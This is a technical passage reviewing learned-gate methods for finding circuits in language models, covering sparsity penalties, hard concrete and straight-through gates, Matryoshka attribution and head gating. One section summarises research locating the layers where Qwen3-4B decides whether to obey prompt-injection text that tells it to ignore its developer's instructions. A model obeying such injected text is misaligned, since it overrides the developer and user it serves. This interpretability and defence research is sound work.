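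$$\mathbb{E}_A[\log p_g(y \mid x)] + \lambda_{\text{KL}}\, \mathbb{E}_B[\text{KL}(p_{\text{full}} \,\|\, p_g)] + \lambda_1 \sum_i (1 - g_i)$$

Set $A$ contains the false claims, and minimising the first term makes them less likely. Set $B$ contains ordinary prompts with the model's own answers, on which the gated model should stay close to the original. The penalty falls on closed gates because the aim is to remove only a small set of neurons, whereas a search for a sufficient circuit penalises open gates. Nam and colleagues use two opposed penalties of this kind on attention heads. Even when a removal succeeds, the model may also store the same knowledge elsewhere, as Zhang, Zhong and colleagues acknowledge.

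### Why penalising the sum leaves gates half open

The simplest sparsity penalty is $\lambda \sum_i g_i$, a constant times the sum of the gates. A gate between 0 and 1 stops moving when closing it further would raise the task loss $L$ as fast as it lowers the penalty, which is when $\partial L / \partial g_i = -\lambda$. This can happen at any value between 0 and 1.

Suppose the task loss for one component is $L(g) = c\,(1-g)^2$. Like the KL divergence, it is flat at $g = 1$, so lowering the gate slightly from 1 barely raises the loss but immediately reduces the penalty. Even an essential component's gate therefore drops below 1. The sum of loss and penalty is smallest at $g = 1 - \lambda/(2c)$. For $\lambda = 0.5$, the gate ends at 0.75 for a component with $c = 1$ and at 0.375 for one with $c = 0.4$.

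Rounding at 0.5 fully opens the first gate and closes the second, which raises the second component's contribution to the loss from 0.16 to 0.4. With ten such components whose effects add up, the loss rises from about 1.6 to 4, even though the gated model found by the search worked fairly well.

Normalisation makes the problem worse. In the earlier example of an output ten times as long as the rest of the residual stream, the effect $s(g)$ hardly falls until the gate is nearly closed. Maximising $s(g) - 0.5g$ gives a gate of 0.25, which keeps 93 per cent of the effect for a quarter of the penalty. Rounding the gate to 0 then removes a component that was working almost normally.

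A penalty on the number of non-zero gates would be the same for a gate at 0.25 as for a gate at 1, so shrinking a gate would not reduce the penalty unless the gate reached zero. But the count changes only in whole-number jumps, so it has no useful gradient. Gradient descent needs a smooth substitute, and whether one is available depends on how the search represents a gate.

### Four ways to represent a gate

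A gate must stay between 0 and 1, but gradient descent can move a number outside that range. Three of the four usual methods therefore train an unrestricted number $\theta$ (written $\log\alpha$ for hard concrete gates) and compute the gate $g$ from it. By the chain rule, the task loss then changes $\theta$ in proportion to $\partial L/\partial g$ times the slope $\partial g/\partial\theta$ in the table.

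| Method | Gate in the forward pass | Slope in the backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | $\sigma(\theta)$ | $g(1-g)$ |
| Clipping | $g$ itself, reset to 0 or 1 if a step takes it outside | 1 |
| Hard concrete | $\min(1, \max(0,\, 1.2s - 0.1))$, with $s$ random | $1.2\,s(1-s)/0.66$ if $0 < g < 1$, otherwise 0 |
| Straight-through | 1 if $\sigma(\theta) > 0.5$, otherwise 0 | $\sigma(\theta)(1-\sigma(\theta))$ |

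A sigmoid gate is smooth but never reaches 0 or 1, so it never fully ablates a component. Its slope is also close to zero at both ends. It is 0.25 at $\theta = 0$ but only 0.0066 at $\theta = 5$, so a gate that starts open is slow to close.

One remedy is to use $\sigma(\theta/\tau)$ and lower the temperature $\tau$ during training. Arora and colleagues tested a baseline that lowers $\tau$ from 50 to 0.1, which moves a gate with $\theta = 1$ from 0.505 to 0.99995. Most gates therefore end close to 0 or 1, but by then their slopes are so small that training can hardly correct a mistake. Training also starts with every gate near one half, far from the intact model.

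With clipping, the optimizer updates the gate value directly. After each step, any value below 0 becomes 0 and any value above 1 becomes 1. Zhang and colleagues use this method for the neuron gates in their unlearning work. Gates can reach exactly 0 or 1, and a closed gate still receives its full derivative, so it can reopen if that lowers the loss. The weakness is that clipping doesn't push intermediate values toward 0 or 1, so a gate that settles at 0.4 under the penalty on the sum stays there until rounding.

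### Hard concrete gates and the count of open gates

A hard concrete gate is random. Louizos and colleagues devised it for pruning networks, and Haider and colleagues use their standard settings. At each training step the search draws $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and computes

$$s = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\log u - \log(1-u) + \log\alpha}{0.66}\right), \qquad g = \min(1, \max(0,\; 1.2s - 0.1))$$

The value $s$ lies strictly between 0 and 1. Multiplying it by 1.2 and subtracting 0.1 stretches its range to between −0.1 and 1.1. Clipping then sets values below 0 to exactly 0 and values above 1 to exactly 1. The temperature of 0.66 controls how often the draws land near the ends. The learned number, $\log\alpha$, shifts the distribution towards open or closed.

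The chance of a non-zero gate has a simple formula. The gate is above zero when $1.2s - 0.1 > 0$, so when $s > 1/12$. Undoing the sigmoid turns this into

$$\log\frac{u}{1-u} > -\log\alpha + 0.66\,\log\tfrac{1}{11} = -\log\alpha - 1.58$$

Because $u$ is uniform, the left side exceeds $-x$ with probability $\sigma(x)$. Therefore

$$P(g > 0) = \sigma(\log\alpha + 1.58)$$

At $\log\alpha = 0$, the probability that the gate is nonzero is $\sigma(1.58) \approx 0.83$, so the gate is exactly 0 in 17 per cent of draws. By symmetry, it is exactly 1 in another 17 per cent, and it is between 0 and 1 in the remaining 66 per cent. A search that starts near the intact model therefore needs a higher initial $\log\alpha$. At $\log\alpha = 4$, the gate is exactly 1 in 92 per cent of draws.

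Adding these probabilities over all components gives the expected number of non-zero gates:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{number open}] = \sum_i \sigma(\log\alpha_i + 1.58)$$

For 100 gates at $\log\alpha = 0$, the expected number of open gates is 83. Each draw has a whole number of open gates, but the expectation is a smooth function of every $\log\alpha_i$, so gradient descent can lower it directly. Its slope with respect to $\log\alpha_i$ is $p_i(1-p_i)$, where $p_i$ is the chance that gate $i$ is non-zero. A gate value of 0.25 counts as much as a value of 1, so the penalty is no lower for a component kept at low strength.

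Hard concrete gates fail differently, because a gate that clipping has set to exactly 0 gets no gradient from the task loss. At $\log\alpha = -6$ the gate is non-zero in only about 1 per cent of draws, so if the search closes a useful component too early, its gate rarely gets the gradient that could reopen it. Sampling also makes each training step noisier, because every batch runs through a different mixture of open and closed components.

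### Straight-through gates

A straight-through gate is always 0 or 1 when the model runs. The step from 0 to 1 has no usable gradient, so the gate can't learn without a substitute. The straight-through estimator supplies one by treating the gate as a sigmoid in the backward pass only. *Routing Absorption in Sparse Attention* (Aquino-Michaels, 2026) trained a small model with 0-or-1 gates on its attention weights and no substitute gradient. The model's perplexity was 71.22 with the trained gates and 71.24 with random ones.

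*Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* trains its gates this way. Each gate starts at 5.0, in the flat part of the sigmoid where gradients are small, but AdamW rescales each gate's step to roughly the learning rate of 0.01. A gate that the penalty steadily pushes down can therefore reach the threshold at $\theta = 0$ in about 500 steps.

The derivative always comes from a model whose gates are at 0 or 1, so it misses what happens at values in between. For the simplest version, which passes the gradient to the scores unchanged, Arora and colleagues prove that the search only accumulates first-order attribution scores, recomputed under the current set of ablations, along with their errors.

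Two redundant components can make their gates oscillate. While both gates are open, neither derivative offsets the penalty, so both values of $\theta$ decrease. If they cross the threshold together, the behaviour disappears, both derivatives become large, and both gates reopen. Differences between batches will usually break the tie, but which component stays is then random. Oscillation is also a reason to keep the best gates seen during training, as *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* does, although choosing them based on single batches of eight sequences is noisy.

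One such failure occurred on the names task in Qwen-2.5 0.5B, where Arora and colleagues' simplest straight-through version scored 0.25, no better than a random ordering, while the same method with smooth gates scored 1.56. Adding random noise to the selection raised the straight-through score to 1.45, but it lowered the average over twelve combinations of model and task from 1.70 to 1.46.

### The drop on rounding

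Straight-through gates need no rounding, because every model run during the search already has gates of 0 or 1. The other three methods may produce a final model that was never run during the search.

Hard concrete gates reduce this gap but do not close it. Haider and colleagues keep a component if $\log\alpha > -1.58$, which by the formula above means its gate was non-zero in more than half of the draws. A gate just above this threshold was exactly 0 in almost half of the draws and exactly 1 in only about 4 per cent, but the final model fixes it at 1. If many gates end up near the threshold, the rounded circuit can behave quite differently from the random mixtures sampled in training. This would show up in a histogram of the learned values before rounding, and in a comparison of the loss immediately before and after rounding.

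However, training with 0-or-1 gates isn't always better. Arora and colleagues compared smooth gates with 0-or-1 gates trained using the smooth gates' gradient, and rounded both for the test. For whole heads and MLP blocks, smooth training scored 2.06 and 0-or-1 training scored 1.96. For edges the order was reversed, with 6.59 for smooth training and 6.88 for 0-or-1 training.

### Learning all circuit sizes in one run

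A search with a fixed penalty returns a circuit of one size. The researcher controls that size only indirectly, through $\lambda$, and has to train again to get another. Bhaskar and colleagues set a target share of closed gates instead, but this still gives one size per run. Matryoshka attribution, named after Russian nesting dolls, does without the penalty altogether. Each component has a score $s_i$, and at every training step the method draws a random budget $k$ and sets the gates to

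$$g_i = \sigma(s_i + c_k), \qquad \text{with } c_k \text{ chosen so that } \sum_i g_i = k$$

A larger budget raises $c_k$, which raises every gate, so the components stay in the same order. After training, the circuit of size $k$ consists of the $k$ components with the highest scores, so each circuit contains all the smaller ones.

Since the gates must add up to $k$, one can only open at the expense of others. The gradient for a score is

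$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_i} = g_i(1-g_i)\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial g_i} - \text{weighted average of } \frac{\partial L}{\partial g_j} \text{ over all gates}\right)$$

A component's score rises only if opening its gate lowers the loss by more than the average. The factor $g_i(1-g_i)$ concentrates the updates on components near the boundary between kept and removed. At the first step all scores are zero, so every gate has the same value, $k/n$ for $n$ components. Averaged over budgets, the first update is a weighted version of integrated gradients. Later updates differ because the scores have changed which gates are open.

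The method avoids choosing one sparsity level, but it assumes good circuits are nested. The best circuit of ten components may not be part of the best circuit of twenty. Arora and colleagues checked this by training separate gates at different sparsity levels. On average, the larger circuit contained 97 per cent of the smaller one's components with sigmoid gates and 90 per cent with hard concrete gates. The assumption therefore mostly holds on these tasks, though the overlap with hard concrete gates fell to 80 per cent on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1-8B.

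The researcher also has to choose how often to draw each budget. Uniform draws are mostly large, while log-uniform draws give small circuits much more weight. The table shows how much this matters for Llama-3.1-8B with a gate on every MLP neuron at every token position, averaged over eight grammar and arithmetic tasks. The first score is the logit difference, averaged over circuit sizes with most of the weight on large circuits. The second is the share of prompts on which the circuit prefers the right answer, averaged with heavy weight on small circuits.

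| Method | Logit difference | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka, uniform budgets | 6.22 | 0.56 |
| Matryoshka, log-uniform budgets | 3.90 | 0.62 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.47 | 0.60 |
| Sigmoid gates, one sparsity level | 4.76 | 0.25 |
| Hard concrete gates, one sparsity level | 2.85 | 0.19 |

Matryoshka attribution has a large lead on the logit difference, which it was trained to maximise. When the measure is correct answers, log-uniform budgets do only slightly better than integrated gradients, and uniform budgets do worse. In these results, learning the gate values offers a modest gain for someone who wants a small circuit.

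The last two rows come from gates trained for one size and tested at all sizes, which puts them at a disadvantage. Arora and colleagues therefore also trained these gates at many sparsity levels, using about 50 times the compute of a Matryoshka run. For whole heads and MLP blocks, this cut their average deficit on the logit difference from 0.59 to 0.21 for sigmoid gates and from 0.44 to 0.21 for hard concrete gates.

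### Why the weights must stay frozen

If the weights were trained along with the gates, a gate's value would no longer measure how much the original model depends on the component it scales. A gate of 0.1 on an attention head, with output weights ten times as large, gives exactly the same model as a gate of 1 with the original weights. Training could therefore lower the penalty without changing the model's output, by shrinking gates and enlarging weights. Even a fully closed gate would be weak evidence that the original model didn't need the component, because the rest of the model could learn to compensate for its removal.

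Aquino-Michaels measured this kind of compensation, which he calls routing absorption. Unlike the gates discussed so far, his are computed from the input by a small network, which produces a separate gate for each pair of token positions. Each gate acts on the attention weight between its two positions. He compared learned gates with fixed random gates, first with all of Qwen3-1.7B frozen and then with the attention parameters in some of its 28 layers trainable.

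| Layers free to train | Perplexity, learned gates | Perplexity, random gates | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.71 | 42.26 | 31.55 |
| 2 | 10.13 | 23.07 | 12.94 |
| 4 | 10.03 | 21.04 | 11.01 |
| 8 | 10.48 | 17.40 | 6.92 |

When everything else is frozen, only the gates can improve the model, and learning them makes a great difference. As more layers train, the advantage of learned gates over random ones shrinks by 78 per cent, almost entirely because the model with random gates gets better. Some of that improvement would come from the extra training alone, but most of it must be adaptation to the random gates, because the model with learned gates received the same training and stayed near 10.

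Learned gates kept hardly any advantage over random ones when a 31-million-parameter model trained together with its gates from the start. Perplexity was 48.73 with learned gates and 49.83 with random ones. When Aquino-Michaels instead froze a normally trained copy and learned only the gates, perplexity was 37.29 with learned gates and 46.86 with random ones, and nearly all of the improvement came within 500 steps.

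Joint training also made the switch to 0-or-1 gates far more damaging. Aquino-Michaels took the model trained jointly with smooth gates, fitted new gates to predict its largest attention weights, and kept only the 64 highest-ranked positions for each token. Perplexity rose to 601.6, compared with 48.6 when the same procedure was applied to the normally trained model. The new gates identified the largest attention weights almost equally well in both models, but the jointly trained model had come to depend on the partial values of the smooth gates.

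These figures may not carry over to gates with one fixed value per component, but the compensation should, since the rescaling argument applies to any gate that multiplies a component's output. Voita and colleagues' translation encoder, which was trained together with its gates, may be an example of this compensation.

### Changing the weights on purpose

In *Circuit Condensation*, Senthil Kumar (2026) uses this adaptation deliberately, training the model so that a chosen behaviour needs fewer edges. This makes the circuit small enough to examine exhaustively. A researcher can test all 8,192 subsets of a 13-edge circuit, but testing every subset of a 400-edge circuit is impossible.

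The method uses 0-or-1 edge gates but doesn't learn them by gradient descent. In each round, it ranks the open edges by integrated gate derivatives and closes the lowest 30 per cent, replacing their values with values from a corrupted prompt. It then trains a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the frozen ones, to restore the original model's output through the remaining edges. It keeps the round only if accuracy on the task stays within 5 percentage points of the full model's and perplexity on other text rises by no more than 5 per cent. Otherwise it undoes the round and tries a smaller cut.

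The adapter's training loss is the KL divergence from the original model's output. A loss based on the right answer would let the adapter relearn the task through the remaining edges, and the resulting circuit would have little to do with the original computation. Matching the original output makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, because different internal computations can produce the same output.

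Across four tasks and eight models, the condensed circuits were smaller than those from integrated gradients on the frozen model in 30 of 32 combinations, by a factor of 8.1 on average. Running the same search without the adapter gave larger circuits in 29 of the 32, so the reduction comes mainly from changing the weights. The reduction varied by task, from a factor of about 18 for completing names and repeated sequences to 2.7 for Python documentation. In Qwen3-0.6B, the condensed circuit for documentation was larger than the frozen model's, with 1,877 edges compared to 798.

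It is less certain how well a condensed circuit reflects the original model. Senthil Kumar reports that condensed circuits predicted the original model's errors better than frozen circuits with the same number of edges in 10 of the 11 settings where he could compare them. On the names task, 17 of the condensed circuit's 24 heads had roles already documented in the original model, while a frozen circuit of matching accuracy needed 61 heads, 36 of them without a documented role. This suggests that condensation preserved part of the original mechanism. But the condensed circuit is sufficient only in the adapted model, and the edges that condensation removed may still contribute to the original model's computation.

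## What do gates on whole attention and MLP sublayers show?

A gate on a whole sublayer tests whether a behaviour depends on what one attention or MLP block adds to the residual stream. A 32-layer model has only 64 sublayers, so a researcher can close each gate in turn and measure the exact effect instead of estimating it from a derivative. Plotting the effects by layer shows at which depths the behaviour depends on attention and at which it depends on MLP blocks.

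Attention gates and MLP gates support different conclusions because only attention moves information between token positions. Suppose a model still answers correctly when a researcher closes all the attention gates above layer 20. Everything the answer needs from earlier tokens must then have reached the last position by layer 20. If closing the MLP gates above layer 20 makes the answer wrong, the model still needs those MLP blocks to process the information. These tests can show which kind of block and which range of layers a behaviour depends on, but not which heads moved the information or which neurons processed it.

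### Opposite effects inside one block can cancel

An attention block's output is the sum of its heads' outputs after the output projection, so a gate on the block scales every head by the same amount:

$$g\,(o_1 + o_2 + \ldots + o_n)$$

If one head helps and another harms, the gate controls only their combined effect. Suppose three heads in a block make the following additive contributions to the logit difference between the right and wrong answers.

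| | Head A | Head B | Head C | Whole block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the logit difference | +3.0 | −2.6 | +0.1 | +0.5 |
| Change when the gate closes | −3.0 | +2.6 | −0.1 | −0.5 |

Closing the block's gate lowers the score by 0.5, the same drop as for a block with one weak head and no opposing heads. The block's gate can't raise the score above 0.5, while separate head gates can raise it to 3.1 by closing only head B. A sparsity penalty can make this worse. If the penalty is 0.6 per open gate, a search with one gate per block closes the gate, because keeping it open adds only 0.5 to the score. This also removes head A. With one gate per head and the same penalty, the search would keep A and close the other two.

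The derivatives cancel as well, even in a real network where the heads' effects don't simply add up. By the chain rule, for a score $m$ in the intact model,

$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial g_{\text{block}}} = \sum_h \frac{\partial m}{\partial g_h}$$

A block derivative near zero can mean that none of the heads matters or that strong heads offset each other. The same is true of the neurons in an MLP block. Effects at different token positions can also offset each other, because a gate with the same value at every position combines the tokens where a block helps with those where it does harm.

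### Activation Scaling

In *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024) avoided cancellation between token positions by giving each position its own multiplier. They wanted to switch a model's answer between two candidates by rescaling a few of its internal vectors. Their two tasks were the names task and one in which the prompt gives the wrong city as a country's capital and then asks for the capital.

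The multipliers can go in three places in each layer: on the attention block's output, on the MLP block's output, and on the residual stream after the layer. At each chosen place and token position, the method replaces the vector $h$ with

$$\tilde h = h\,(1 + \beta\alpha)$$

The number $\alpha$ is learned, and the experimenter sets $\beta$. The model is unchanged when $\beta = 0$, should favor the right answer when $\beta = 1$, and should favor the wrong one when $\beta = -1$. If $\alpha = -0.4$, the multiplier $1 + \beta\alpha$ shrinks the vector to 0.6 times its size when $\beta = 1$ and enlarges it to 1.4 times its size when $\beta = -1$. The multiplier can also be negative, which reverses the vector. It acts as a gate only when it lies between 0 and 1.

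Training balances three objectives. Effectiveness requires the answer to switch both ways. Write $c$ and $w$ for the logits of the right and wrong answers, with a subscript for the sign of $\beta$. The loss for one prompt is

$$\max(0,\; w_+ - c_+ + k) + \max(0,\; c_- - w_- + k)$$

which is zero once the intended answer leads by the margin $k$ in both directions. Faithfulness penalises the KL divergence between the altered and the original predictions, so that the intervention leaves unrelated tokens alone. The divergence also covers the two candidate answers, so this term works against the switch itself to some extent. Minimality penalises the sum of the absolute values of $\alpha$, and Stoehr and colleagues treat any multiplier with $|\alpha|$ below 0.01 as unchanged.

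This penalty applies to any change from the intact model, unlike the penalty in a circuit search. A component with $\alpha = 0$ may be essential to the answer, since the result shows only that switching the answer didn't require rescaling that component. The size of $\alpha$ also depends on the training set-up, since a larger margin, more training or a weaker penalty pushes the values further from zero.

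The study's baseline was steering vectors, learned vectors that the experimenter adds to the activations. They can change an activation's direction as well as its length, but they need far more parameters than the multipliers. For a 19-token prompt in the 48-layer GPT-2 XL, with one site per layer, there are 912 multipliers compared with 1,459,200 steering parameters.

Stoehr and colleagues trained both methods in GPT-2 Small under many combinations of margin and penalty, and kept the settings that no other setting beat on two objectives at once. Each method produced about half of these settings when the objectives were effectiveness and faithfulness, but the multipliers produced about 85 per cent when the objectives were effectiveness and minimality.

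The multipliers did worse in a test of transfer to new prompts. In the table, a score of 0 means the answer always switched in both directions, and lower scores mean the intended answer fell further short.

| Method | Training prompts | Test prompts | Different wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multipliers | −0.99 | −1.57 | −2.66 |
| Steering vectors | −0.06 | −0.12 | −2.16 |
| Multipliers computed from the activation | −0.11 | −0.30 | −2.10 |

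The fixed multipliers did worse even on the training prompts, so poor transfer is only part of the problem. All three methods used the same penalties and margin, which may not have suited the fixed multipliers. The last row shows an extension that computes $\alpha$ from the direction of the vector that $\alpha$ scales, so it also works on prompts of different lengths.

The multipliers have an advantage in locating a behaviour, which these scores don't measure. When Stoehr and colleagues fitted steering vectors to the same prompt five times, the directions differed each time, but the changes in length were more consistent. The multipliers also picked out many of the same places as activation patching and attribution patching.

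In GPT-2 XL, the learned multipliers enlarged the residual stream at the token for the correct name, around layers 15 to 20, and shrank it at the token for the wrong one. A single multiplier per layer would have merged these opposite adjustments. But a multiplier on the stream doesn't gate the layer where it is applied, because the next sublayer normalises the stream first and so receives the same input as before. Instead, doubling the stream after layer 15 halves the relative weight of everything that later sublayers add at that position.

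The largest models in the study were GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, and Pythia-1.4B, and both tasks used short synthetic prompts. Stoehr and colleagues expected compute to be the only obstacle to gating larger models. Later studies have learned gates in models of 8 billion parameters, but on smaller components. Nam and colleagues gate single attention heads, and Arora and colleagues gate single MLP neurons. Keng and Sun stay closer to the sublayer level, using one weight for each MLP block and each attention head of Llama-3.1-8B.

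### Closing MLP blocks and heads in Llama-3.1-8B

The learned weights in the jargon study rescale only direct contributions to the logits, so they are not ablation gates. Keng and Sun also ran a true ablation, setting the outputs of heads and MLP blocks to zero inside the forward pass. They compared a general-purpose Llama-3.1-8B with UltraMedical, a version fine-tuned on medical text. Each model has 1,024 heads and 32 MLP blocks. They ranked these 1,056 components by how often each one's direct contribution alone picks the right answer. They then removed increasingly large sets of the highest-ranked components and compared the results with random removals.

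One task was to choose the right definition of a medical term from five options. The general model scored 76.1 per cent and UltraMedical 74.1. Removing components in ranked order lowered accuracy to the chance level of 20 per cent by the 20th removal, while random removals lowered it more gradually. The task therefore depends heavily on a small set of components, mostly in the upper half of the network. Some of them may handle the answer letters rather than medical knowledge, because the ranking favours components that push directly towards a letter.

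The random comparison may also exaggerate the difference. A set of 20 drawn uniformly at random from all components would contain 0.6 MLP blocks on average, whereas the targeted set includes at least layer 29's MLP block, which is among the top four. A whole MLP block can do much more than one head. Random sets with the same number of MLP blocks as the targeted set would be a fairer control.

The other task was to decide whether a word in a medical note is jargon. Accuracy fell only slightly under both kinds of removal, and the two curves stayed close together. Keng and Sun conclude that this task relies on many components at once. The evidence for that is weak, because the general model scored 58.8 per cent and UltraMedical 53.1 on a test where guessing gives 50. Even a perfectly chosen ablation could lower these scores by only about 9 and 3 points.

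The MLP block of layer 29 also has opposite effects on two tasks. It is one of the best components for choosing definitions, but on the jargon question it pushes UltraMedical so strongly towards answering "jargon" that the learned weights cut its direct contribution to 0.0001 of its original size. The full set of learned weights raised UltraMedical's accuracy from 53.1 to 56.1 per cent. A single gate fitted to a mixture of the two tasks would average the block's helpful and harmful effects, just as a block's gate does with opposing heads.

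### An intervention can work far from the computation

A prompt injection is text in a model's input that tells the model to ignore its developer's instructions. In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for the layers that control whether a model obeys such text. They mainly studied Qwen3-4B, a 36-layer model, acting as a company's customer service assistant.

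In runs where the model had obeyed the attack, they changed its internal state at the last token of the prompt. In the full version, they replaced the residual stream after a given layer with its average over runs where the model had resisted. In the two sublayer versions, they replaced only the attention block's or the MLP block's output. A sublayer replacement is equivalent to a fully closed gate that uses the average from resistant runs as its replacement value. The table gives the percentage of runs that switched from obeying to resisting.

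| Layer | Full residual stream | Attention only | MLP only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7.1 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 16 | 15.5 | 6.0 | 9.5 |
| 24 | 90.5 | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| 28 | 89.3 | 7.1 | 21.4 |
| 36 | 88.1 | 7.1 | 17.9 |

At layer 24, each sublayer alone recovers about 24 per cent of the full effect (21.4 divided by 90.5). The full replacement is much stronger because it overwrites the entire residual stream, which after layer 24 is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of 48 sublayers.

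A simple example shows why this doesn't locate the computation. Suppose each of the first 24 layers adds one unit in favour of obeying, and the model obeys if the total is above 12. Setting layer 24's own contribution to zero leaves 23 units, so the model still obeys. Setting the whole stream to zero at layer 24 removes all 24 units, so it doesn't obey. The second intervention changes the answer even though layer 24 contributed no more than any other layer. Wen and colleagues also describe layer 24 as a point of leverage, not as the place where the model computes the decision.

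The replacement probably has a weak effect at earlier layers because it changes only the last token's stream, so the attack remains in the streams of earlier tokens. After a replacement at layer 8, the attention blocks above it can copy information from the attack to the last position again. By layer 24, the model has probably finished most of this copying.

The sublayer results don't prove that layer 24 contributes little. Each run either switches or doesn't, so the percentages for separate replacements need not sum to the percentage for a joint one. Replacing both outputs of layer 24 together could switch far more than 43 per cent of runs. Finding where the preference for obeying builds up would require gating the sublayers of many earlier layers jointly. The multipliers that Stoehr and colleagues placed on the residual stream have the same ambiguity, since a large change at layer 15 may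 act on information from any earlier layer.

The strength of the effect also depends on the prompts and the model. With more varied attacks from two public collections, the full replacement still worked best at layer 24 but switched only 12.2 per cent of runs. When Qwen3-4B wrote out its reasoning before answering, the highest rate was 21 per cent, at layer 31. Wen and colleagues suggest that in this case the decision is spread over many generated tokens, which an intervention on one prompt token can't control.

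### Gates that train together with the model

Some researchers build gates into the sublayers to save compute or to reuse layers, and train them together with the weights. Laitenberger, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *What Layers When*, add a gate to each attention and MLP block of a pre-trained model and then fine-tune everything. Their method, GateSkip, computes the gate from the residual stream:

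$$h_{\text{new}} = h + f(h) \odot \sigma(Wh + b)$$

The symbol $\odot$ stands for entry-by-entry multiplication. The gate can be a vector, with a separate value for each entry of the stream, or a scalar that scales the whole output. Both kinds take new values at every token. At each layer, the model ranks the tokens by their average gate value and skips the sublayer for those with the lowest averages.

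On reasoning tasks in Llama-3.2-1B, vector gates reached 23.2 per cent accuracy at 15 per cent compute savings, compared with 20.4 per cent for scalar gates. But on tasks where the model only ranks given answers, scalar gates did better at 30 per cent savings, scoring 33.7 against 32.7 for vector gates.

These scores measure how well a gate selects tokens to skip in a model that has adapted to skipping. When Laitenberger and colleagues fine-tuned the model before freezing it and training vector gates, accuracy at 15 per cent savings fell from 23.2 to 12.7 per cent. Much of GateSkip's performance comes from changes to the weights, so its gates are poor evidence about the original model.

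Gate values indicate a token's importance only relative to the other tokens in the same layer, so a gate of 0.69 doesn't mean that the model needs 69 per cent of the block's output. In the one attention layer that Laitenberger and colleagues plot in detail, the gate values cluster around 0.685 and 0.692 for tokens to be skipped and around 0.702 for tokens to be kept. Moving a gate from 0.69 to 0.70 changes the block's output by about 1.5 per cent, but it can determine whether the block runs for that token.

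This makes it risky to treat the gates as explanations. In a prompt asking how to build a chemical weapon, the tokens for "chemical weapon" and "please" had especially high gate values. Laitenberger and colleagues propose using such values to check whether a refusal responds to the right part of the prompt. Closing the gates at those tokens would test this, because the refusal should change if it depends on them.

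Looped transformers allow a more direct comparison between gate values and ablation effects. These models run a block of layers several times with the same weights. In the small models from Kolokolov's *Loop-Count Schedules in Looped Transformers* (2026), the first pass through each block has no gates. On every later pass, one learned scalar multiplies the attention output and another multiplies the MLP output. The gates start at 0.5 and are trained together with the weights.

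Kolokolov trained the same six-block design on the same data and varied only the number of passes. When the model always made two passes, the gates in the fifth block ended at 1.00 for attention and 0.96 for the MLP. With a random number of passes from one to six, they ended at 0.46 and 0.37. With a random number from two to four, they ended at 1.00 and 0.83. The gates were probably lower in the one-to-six case because a model that sometimes has to predict after a single pass must compute most of its prediction in that pass, leaving only small corrections for later ones.

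Setting all the second-pass gates to zero makes a model identical to one that makes only a single pass, so the loss after one pass gives the exact effect of closing them all together. The table compares this effect with the average of the 12 gates in each model.

| Passes during training | Average gate | Loss, two passes | Loss, one pass | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 2 | 0.67 | 2.919 | 4.956 | 2.037 |
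| 2 to 4 | 0.63 | 2.927 | 4.602 | 1.675 |
| 1 to 6 | 0.33 | 2.932 | 3.001 | 0.069 |

The three models predict text almost equally well with two passes. Between the first and last rows, the average gate value falls by half, but the effect of closing the gates falls by a factor of about 30. The training schedule changed the weights as well as the gates. Removing the second pass severely harms prediction in a model that was never trained to predict after one pass, but has little effect in a model that was.

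## What do gates on attention heads show?

Gating each attention head separately can distinguish effects that a single gate on the whole block would combine. The gate on a helpful head can stay open while the gate on a harmful head in the same layer closes, so researchers can use the fitted gates to label each head by its role. But researchers fit all the gates jointly, and refitting them on the same model and task often gives a head a different label.

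### Fitting the gates three times

Causal head gating, the method of Nam and colleagues, addresses an ambiguity in any single fit of the gates. When gradient descent adjusts the gates to make the right text more likely, a helpful head's gate rises and a harmful head's gate falls. If a head doesn't affect the task, its gate receives no gradient and stays roughly where it started. A final value near 1 may therefore mean that the task needs the head, or only that the gate started near 1 and received no gradient.

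Nam and colleagues therefore fit the gates three times. The first fit has no penalty. The other two both start from its result and add a weak push, one towards 1 and the other towards 0. They call the resulting sets of gates $G^+$ and $G^-$. All three fits minimise

$$-\sum_{(x,y)} \log p_g(y \mid x) \;-\; \lambda \sum_i \text{clip}(\theta_i)$$

where $\theta_i$ is the unrestricted number behind gate $i$, so that $g_i = \sigma(\theta_i)$, and the clip function limits it to a fixed range. The first fit sets $\lambda$ to zero. A positive $\lambda$ then gives $G^+$ and a negative one gives $G^-$. Because the last two fits share a starting point, any difference between them comes from the direction of the push.

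| Head | First fit | $G^+$ | $G^-$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | rises | near 1 | near 1 | $G^-$ |
| Interfering | falls | near 0 | near 0 | $1 - G^+$ |
| Irrelevant | hardly moves | near 1 | near 0 | $G^+ \times (1 - G^-)$ |

A facilitating head stays open even when the penalty favours closing it, and an interfering head stays closed even when the penalty favours opening it. An irrelevant head opens or closes as the penalty favours. If such a head has $G^+ = 0.95$ and $G^- = 0.05$, its irrelevance score is $G^+ \times (1 - G^-) = 0.95 \times 0.95 = 0.90$. The paper's running text swaps the two gates, giving $G^- \times (1 - G^+)$, which would score this head 0.0025. The swapped product is large only for a head that closes when the penalty favours opening it and opens when the penalty favours closing it, a case Nam and colleagues report as rare.

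They call the penalty an L1 penalty, but an L1 penalty on the gates would be proportional to their sum, whereas this one is linear in $\theta_i$ within the clipping range. Its gradient with respect to $\theta_i$ is therefore constant in that range, while the task loss's gradient includes the sigmoid's slope as a factor and shrinks as the gate approaches 0 or 1.

Suppose that opening a head's gate lowers the task loss at a constant rate $c$. While the penalty pushes the gate to close, the two forces balance where

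$$c\,g(1-g) = |\lambda|$$

The left side is never larger than $c/4$, so the gate closes whenever $c$ is below $4|\lambda|$. A gate that starts open settles at 0.72 for $c = 5|\lambda|$ and at 0.89 for $c = 10|\lambda|$. In this simple case a helpful head's gate can't settle between 0 and 0.5, so 0.5 is a natural threshold for dividing the heads. However, the result depends on the starting value. With $c = 10|\lambda|$, a gate that starts below 0.11 closes even though the head is useful, because the sigmoid is too flat there for the task loss to reopen it.

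### What the labels predict

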